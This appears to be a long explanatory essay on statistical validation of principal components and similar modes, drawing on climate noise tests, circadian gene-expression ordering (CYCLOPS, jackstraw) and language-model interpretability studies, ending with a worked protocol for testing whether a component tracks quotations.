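Shuffling the data is the wrong test for a wave, because it destroys the smoothness along with any cycle. A random walk would easily pass the permutation test suggested in another comment on *the purposeful drunkard*. PC1 of the 1,000-step walk holds about 61% of the variance, whereas the largest component of a shuffled copy would hold well under 1%. Splitting the observations into two halves doesn't help either, since both halves are equally smooth and give the same waves.

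Climate researchers faced this problem in the 1990s with singular spectrum analysis, which applies PCA to overlapping stretches of a single time series. The available tests mostly compared the result with white noise, in which successive values are independent. Allen and Smith (1996), in *Monte Carlo SSA*, proposed a test against coloured noise, in which they are correlated. The simplest kind is

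xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

where φ sets how much of each value carries over to the next. The analyst estimates φ and the noise variance from the data, simulates many series of the same length, and checks whether a component has more variance than the same pattern has in, say, 95% of the simulations.

The choice of noise can reverse the conclusion. At frequency ω, the variance of this noise is proportional to

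1/(1 − 2φ cos ω + φ²)

With φ = 0.8, this is about 8.5 for a wave with a period of 20 samples. White noise with the same total variance would give 2.8 at every frequency. A component with a value of 8.5 would therefore look three times too strong when compared with white noise, even though the coloured noise alone produces it.

To build an artificial path through a transformer's layers, a researcher could keep the length of each layer's update, randomise its direction, and add up the results. For a training run, one could shuffle the order of the changes between saved copies, which preserves the start, the end and any steady drift. If the artificial path gives the same curve as the real one, the curve is not evidence of distinct stages. An easier check is to shorten the recording. If a random walk of 400 steps is cut to 300, the period of PC2 shrinks from 400 to 300, while a real cycle keeps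 its period.

Researchers can still disagree about which noise model is right. Brookshire claimed in 2022 that earlier analyses of whether human attention fluctuates rhythmically had extreme rates of false positives. *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually*, a reply, argues that Brookshire implemented the non-rhythmic model incorrectly. It also defends shuffling in time as a test for any temporal structure after a given event, periodic or not. A better noise model would probably not settle the matter for a recording as short as the first yeast series, which has 14 samples and one cycle, because a single cycle is hard to distinguish from one slow random fluctuation.

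## How can a mode be validated without a known time variable?

The sampling times of the yeast experiments were a good test of the modes because the SVD had not used them. Alter and colleagues gave each sample an angle in the plane of two modes, and those angles might not have matched the times. Language model activations rarely come with such a variable, so a researcher has to find something else that the decomposition did not use and that the mode could fail to predict.

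### Ordering samples without a clock

Biologists have had the same problem with human tissue. The activity of many genes follows a daily rhythm, but doctors can't take a biopsy from someone's lung every two hours. Public archives hold over a million human gene expression samples, but almost none has a recorded collection time. *CYCLOPS reveals human transcriptional rhythms in health and disease* (Anafi, Francey and colleagues, 2017) introduced CYCLOPS, a method that estimates the time of each sample from its gene expression alone.

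The method builds on the yeast result. If two eigengenes follow a sine and a cosine, the samples lie on an ellipse, whatever order they come in. In human data, differences in age, diet and genetic make-up mix with the daily rhythm, so the first two eigengenes may not show the ellipse. CYCLOPS therefore keeps enough eigengenes to hold 85% of the variance and passes them to a small autoencoder. This computes two weighted sums of a sample's eigengene values, o₁ and o₂, and divides both by their joint length:

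(a₁, a₂) = (o₁, o₂) / √(o₁² + o₂²)

The result is a point on a circle whose angle is the estimated phase of the sample. A second set of weights rebuilds the eigengene values from a₁ and a₂ alone. Training minimizes the error in the rebuilt values, so it finds the closed loop that best fits the samples.

Anafi's group tested the method on samples whose times they knew but withheld from it. In mouse liver, the correlation between estimated and true times was above 0.9. The method failed in skeletal muscle, cerebellum and brainstem, where the rhythm is weaker, until the researchers restricted it to genes that cycle in the tissue being tested or in most others. In human brain samples from autopsies, the median error against the time of death was 1.7 hours, compared with about 6 hours for random phases.

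The true sampling times for the human lungs were unknown, so the evidence is indirect. The researchers analysed samples from Groningen and Quebec City separately. Among genes that cycled in both, the estimated peak times differed by a median of about 1.2 hours. Known clock genes also peaked in much the same sequence as in mice. The analysis used only human versions of genes that cycle in mouse lungs, so the clock genes probably helped to order the samples. Their apparent rhythm is therefore not surprising, but the method did not fix the sequence of their peaks.

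CYCLOPS returns a phase for every sample even if the data contain no rhythm. To check for one, Anafi and colleagues shuffled each gene's values independently, reran the analysis, and tested whether a circle improved on a straight line more in the real data than in the shuffled data. Data without a rhythm can still pass this test. Suppose two strong influences, such as age and diet, scatter the samples in a round, filled cloud. If the cloud is normally distributed, the best line leaves 50% of its variance unexplained, and the best circle only about 21%. Shuffling removes both influences, so the real data would look significantly circular by comparison. Results in mice support the test better, because orderings that passed it and a related check on smoothness generally matched the true times.

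A correct order around the loop doesn't establish where the cycle starts or which way it runs. The researchers matched the order to clock time using a family of genes whose peak time they knew from mice. *Tumor circadian clock strength influences metastatic potential and predicts patient prognosis* describes a later version of the method that also adjusts for differences between collection sites and can use recorded times for the samples that have them.

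Biologists who study single cells call an inferred order of this kind pseudotime. Many methods look for an order in which neighbouring cells have similar expression. Another method, Oscope, looks for pairs of genes that oscillate together. If two genes follow cos t and cos(t + φ), their values x and y satisfy

x² + y² − 2xy cos φ = sin² φ

This equation describes an ellipse and no longer contains the time t. Oscope checks every pair of genes to find the pairs that best fit an ellipse, and it has recovered the cell cycle from unordered cells. But 5,000 genes form about 12.5 million pairs, so some will fit well by chance. Anafi and colleagues also describe Oscope as highly sensitive to differences between people.

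### Using the same data twice

After a method has put the samples in order, ordinary significance tests are too lenient for judging which genes follow that order, as Anafi's group warns, because the method inferred the order from the same genes.

PCA has the same problem. Genes can seem to follow PC1 only because PC1 was fitted to them. For example, suppose 20 genes have independent random values in 20 samples. If the genes have equal variance, their average squared correlation with PC1 equals PC1's share of the variance, which is typically about 0.18. Their average squared correlation with an unrelated pattern would be 1/19, or about 0.05.

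Chung and Storey (2014), in *Statistical significance of variables driving systematic variation in high-dimensional data*, proposed a correction called the jackstraw, after the game of removing one stick without disturbing the pile. The analyst computes the leading PCs and measures how strongly each gene is associated with them. The analyst then picks a few genes at random, shuffles each one's values across the samples, and recomputes the PCs from the whole table. Most genes are unchanged, so the PCs hardly change. Any association between the new PCs and the shuffled genes comes from overfitting alone. The analyst repeats the shuffling many times, and a gene's p-value is the share of the shuffled genes' associations that are at least as large as its own.

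In simulations where most genes were unrelated to the underlying pattern, the usual test gave these genes p-values that were too small, while the jackstraw gave correct ones. Chung and Storey then applied the jackstraw to the 5,981 yeast genes that Alter and colleagues had analysed. They left out the eleventh sample, taken at 300 minutes, because it looked abnormal. The same sample had fitted poorly in the original analysis. The top two PCs explained 48% of the variance, and 2,998 genes were significantly associated with them at a false discovery rate of 1%.

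That is almost four times the 784 genes that Spellman's group had labelled as regulated by the cell cycle. The jackstraw tests whether a gene follows the two PCs, but showing that the PCs represent the cell cycle requires other evidence. Shuffling a gene's values also destroys any smoothness over time, so a gene that drifts slowly for some other reason could pass the test.

In a network, the jackstraw could identify the MLP neurons that vary with a component. It makes less sense for the coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary. The analyst should shuffle whole passages instead of single tokens, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

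### Networks in which the variable is known

Some tasks supply an outside variable for every input. These tasks can serve as positive controls, cases where a sound method should find something.

Modular addition is the oldest of these. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the complete algorithm of small transformers trained on it. The network represents a number a by the waves cos ωa and sin ωa, where ω is 2πk/p for modulus p and a whole number k. It combines the waves of the inputs a and b so that each possible answer c gets a score of

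cos ω(a + b − c)

The score is highest when c is correct, but a single frequency separates the answers poorly. With a modulus of 97, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets cos(2π/97), or 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The highest-scoring wrong answer varies with the frequency, so combining a few frequencies can distinguish the right answer more clearly.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that Nanda and colleagues found waves of three to eight frequencies in the weights, activations and attention. They confirmed the algorithm with ablations in Fourier space, which remove chosen frequencies instead of chosen neurons. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, also solve modular addition with a few frequencies.

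Modes are easier to validate for modular addition than for most tasks because researchers can derive candidate waves from the mathematics in advance, instead of guessing a component's meaning from examples. But other training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task, so each new network must be tested separately.

The circles of weekdays and months come from models trained on ordinary text, but their existence alone didn't show that models use them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) tests this with questions that require modular addition, such as which day comes a certain number of days after another. It reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer these questions, and describes the circles as the first circular representations in a language model with a demonstrated causal role.

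A model's causal use of the weekday circle in arithmetic doesn't show what the circle does in ordinary text. An activation between Monday and Tuesday might represent a time late on Monday, or the surrounding text might have shifted all seven days in the same way, without any movement around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) describes a way to distinguish these explanations. The researchers collected 49,678 excerpts ending in a weekday, used 16,879 to find the weekday subspace, and kept the rest, from other documents, for the analysis. They made seven versions of each excerpt, identical except for the final day. If the context shifts all seven days together, their activations move but keep the same arrangement.

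The most complete validation in a large language model comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, though it receives only tokens. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the count at every token. They averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve in that six-dimensional space.

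The shape of the curve proves little, because averages that change gradually produce waves under PCA anyway. In a related artificial example, Gurnee and colleagues take 150 vectors in a ring, each similar only to its neighbours, and compress them into five dimensions. The result has the same kind of ripples.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing the leading components from an early layer greatly increased the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. The baseline was removing a random subspace of the same dimension. A random subspace probably contains less variance than the leading components, so a larger effect alone would not be surprising. It is more informative that the large increase occurred only at line breaks, because general damage would have affected other tokens too.

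They also changed the count directly. If μ_c is the average activation for count c, they replaced an activation h whose true count was c₀ with

h − μ_c₀ + μ_c

in three early layers, for the last two tokens of a prompt. The last line of this prompt already had 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit within its limit of 50. Changing the count only within the six components was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

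They then found attention heads that compare the count with the width of earlier lines. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and for the matching width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices act on them, the cosine is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count, so the head responds when a line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. This evidence comes from the weights and doesn't depend on an ablation.

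Gurnee and colleagues caution that the span of a set of PCs may also contain other features in superposition, so removing the span can delete those features too. They think this is less likely here because the model represents the count at nearly every token.

### What can replace the clock

Most components have no variable as clear as a character count. Researchers can still use several weaker checks, which support different conclusions.

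Labels that weren't used in the decomposition can show that a component carries information about a property. Melander and colleagues found their sets of channels without class labels, then compared them with the 1,000 image classes. The sets correlated with the classes more strongly than single channels did. But labels can't show that the network uses the information. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* makes this point about trained classifiers, whose accuracy also depends on the type of classifier and can reflect memorisation. A label may also correlate with some other property, so a component that separates legal from medical texts might be responding to sentence length.

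Predictions on new inputs test whether a description is accurate. In one common version, a language model reads a description of an SAE feature, sees new examples with some tokens marked, and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. A vague description, or one that fits only the top-activating examples, should score badly, but a description can score well and still describe something trivial.

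Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed how large this problem is in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For some versions they used the weights from before training, and for others they replaced each trained matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions.

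The scores for random and trained networks were often similar, particularly in the larger models. They fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network still receives the same words, and a word that always has the same vector leaves a consistent trace in every layer. An SAE can find this trace, and the resulting feature is easy to describe because it responds to a single word.

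The trained and random networks did differ on another measure. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks. Their result means that a readable label is evidence of learning only if the same procedure fails to produce equally good labels in an untrained network. This applies to PCs as much as to SAE features. But finding equally good labels in an untrained network doesn't show that the trained network doesn't use the labeled property, because it may use one that was present before training, such as the identity of the current word.

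Planting known features in artificial data tests the method rather than the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features.

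For PCA, a researcher could add a known direction to some of the real activations and find the strength at which a component recovers it. As with the liver samples, a rare property needs a larger effect. If PC3 has a variance of 4, a property present in 1% of tokens needs a strength of about 20 to match that variance, while one present in half the tokens needs only 4. This test shows which kinds of property PCA could have missed, but not which properties the network has.

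Ablation and steering test whether a direction affects the output. The usual control is a random direction of equal size, but this is a weak control. For a small change, the effect on an output is proportional to the cosine between the direction and the output's gradient. In 4,096 dimensions, that cosine is typically about 1/64 for a random direction, so a direction with a cosine of 0.1 would have more than six times as much effect, even if its label were wrong. Other PCs are a stronger control, because they also lie along directions in which the activations vary. The label should also predict which outputs change and which stay the same.

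Even successful edits need to be compared with a baseline. Korznikov's group trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding parts of them at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of precise edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. They also came close on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72). But one of the baselines is less random than it sounds, because it lets each direction move until its cosine with its random starting point falls to 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can then reach a cosine of 0.6 with it.

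### A worked protocol for PC3

Suppose a researcher computes the PCs of layer 16 in a 32-layer model and suspects that PC3 represents whether a token is inside a quotation. Each of the following steps could prove this wrong.

The researcher collects passages from novels, news, interviews and code, and divides them into three sets with no shared documents. The first is for computing the components, the second for interpreting them and the third for testing. Before the PCA, the researcher removes tokens with massive activations, subtracts the mean, and records how many components and labels the study will examine. If PC3 appears only when those tokens are included, it describes them rather than quotations.

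To check stability, the researcher runs PCA on each half of the first set, then again leaving out one kind of text at a time. If PC3 changes direction but the plane spanned by PC3 and PC4 stays the same, the claim has to be about the plane. If no small subspace containing PC3 is stable, the researcher should drop the claim. Agreement with networks trained from other seeds would be informative but isn't required.

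**Stating the claim.** In the second set, the researcher reads tokens from the whole range of PC3, since the highest-scoring ones may share a theme that the rest lack. The researcher must then state the claim as a rule that a program can apply, here labeling a token 1 if a quotation has opened and not yet closed, and 0 otherwise. The researcher also specifies the direction of the relationship, for instance that PC3 is higher inside quotations. If no such rule fits the second set, the researcher has no claim to test.

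To test the prediction on new text, the researcher measures how well PC3 separates tokens inside quotations from those outside, within each document of the third set. Quotations last for many tokens and activations can change slowly, so shuffling individual labels would make the test too easy to pass. Swapping whole sequences of labels between documents of similar length is better because it keeps the null labels as smooth as the real ones. If PC3 fits its own document's labels no better than the swapped ones, the claim fails.

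PC3 might instead track features that are more common in quoted speech, such as first-person pronouns and short sentences. To test this, the researcher makes pairs of passages that differ only in whether they have an opening quotation mark, and compares PC3 at the same later words. If PC3 doesn't change in the predicted direction, it probably tracks conversational style. The researcher also repeats the analysis on the untrained network, and on the identity of the current token alone, to see how much of the result requires learning. If either predicts the labels as well as PC3 does, the label is no evidence that training created the component.

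**Testing the cause.** Let v be the unit vector along PC3, z a token's position on it, and z′ the position of the same token in the paired passage without the quotation mark. The researcher replaces the activation h with

h + (z′ − z)v

If the model uses PC3 to keep track of quotations, the edit should make a closing quotation mark less likely and hardly change the probabilities of unrelated tokens. The opposite edit, in passages without a quotation, should make a closing mark more likely. The controls make a change of the same size, (z′ − z), along random unit vectors and along other PCs. The causal claim fails if editing PC3 affects the closing mark no more than the controls do, or if it affects unrelated tokens as much as the closing mark. PC3 might still carry the information in that case, since the model could also store it elsewhere. Success would show that this direction can influence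 the output, but an edit can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as with the attention circuit in GPT-2. Finding a later attention head or MLP that reads PC3 would make that possibility less likely.

A researcher who compares 50 components with 20 labels makes 1,000 comparisons, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 50 would pass by chance. The simplest remedy is to use the second set to choose one component and one label, then test only that pair on the third. If the researcher wants to test all 1,000 pairs on the third set, they should record the best score among all the pairs each time they shuffle the labels. PC3's score then has to exceed 95% of these best scores.

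The causal test must also account for the number of components tested. With B random directions as controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). Someone who ablates 50 components and reports the one with the largest effect needs a threshold of 0.05/50, or 0.001, and therefore at least 999 random directions.
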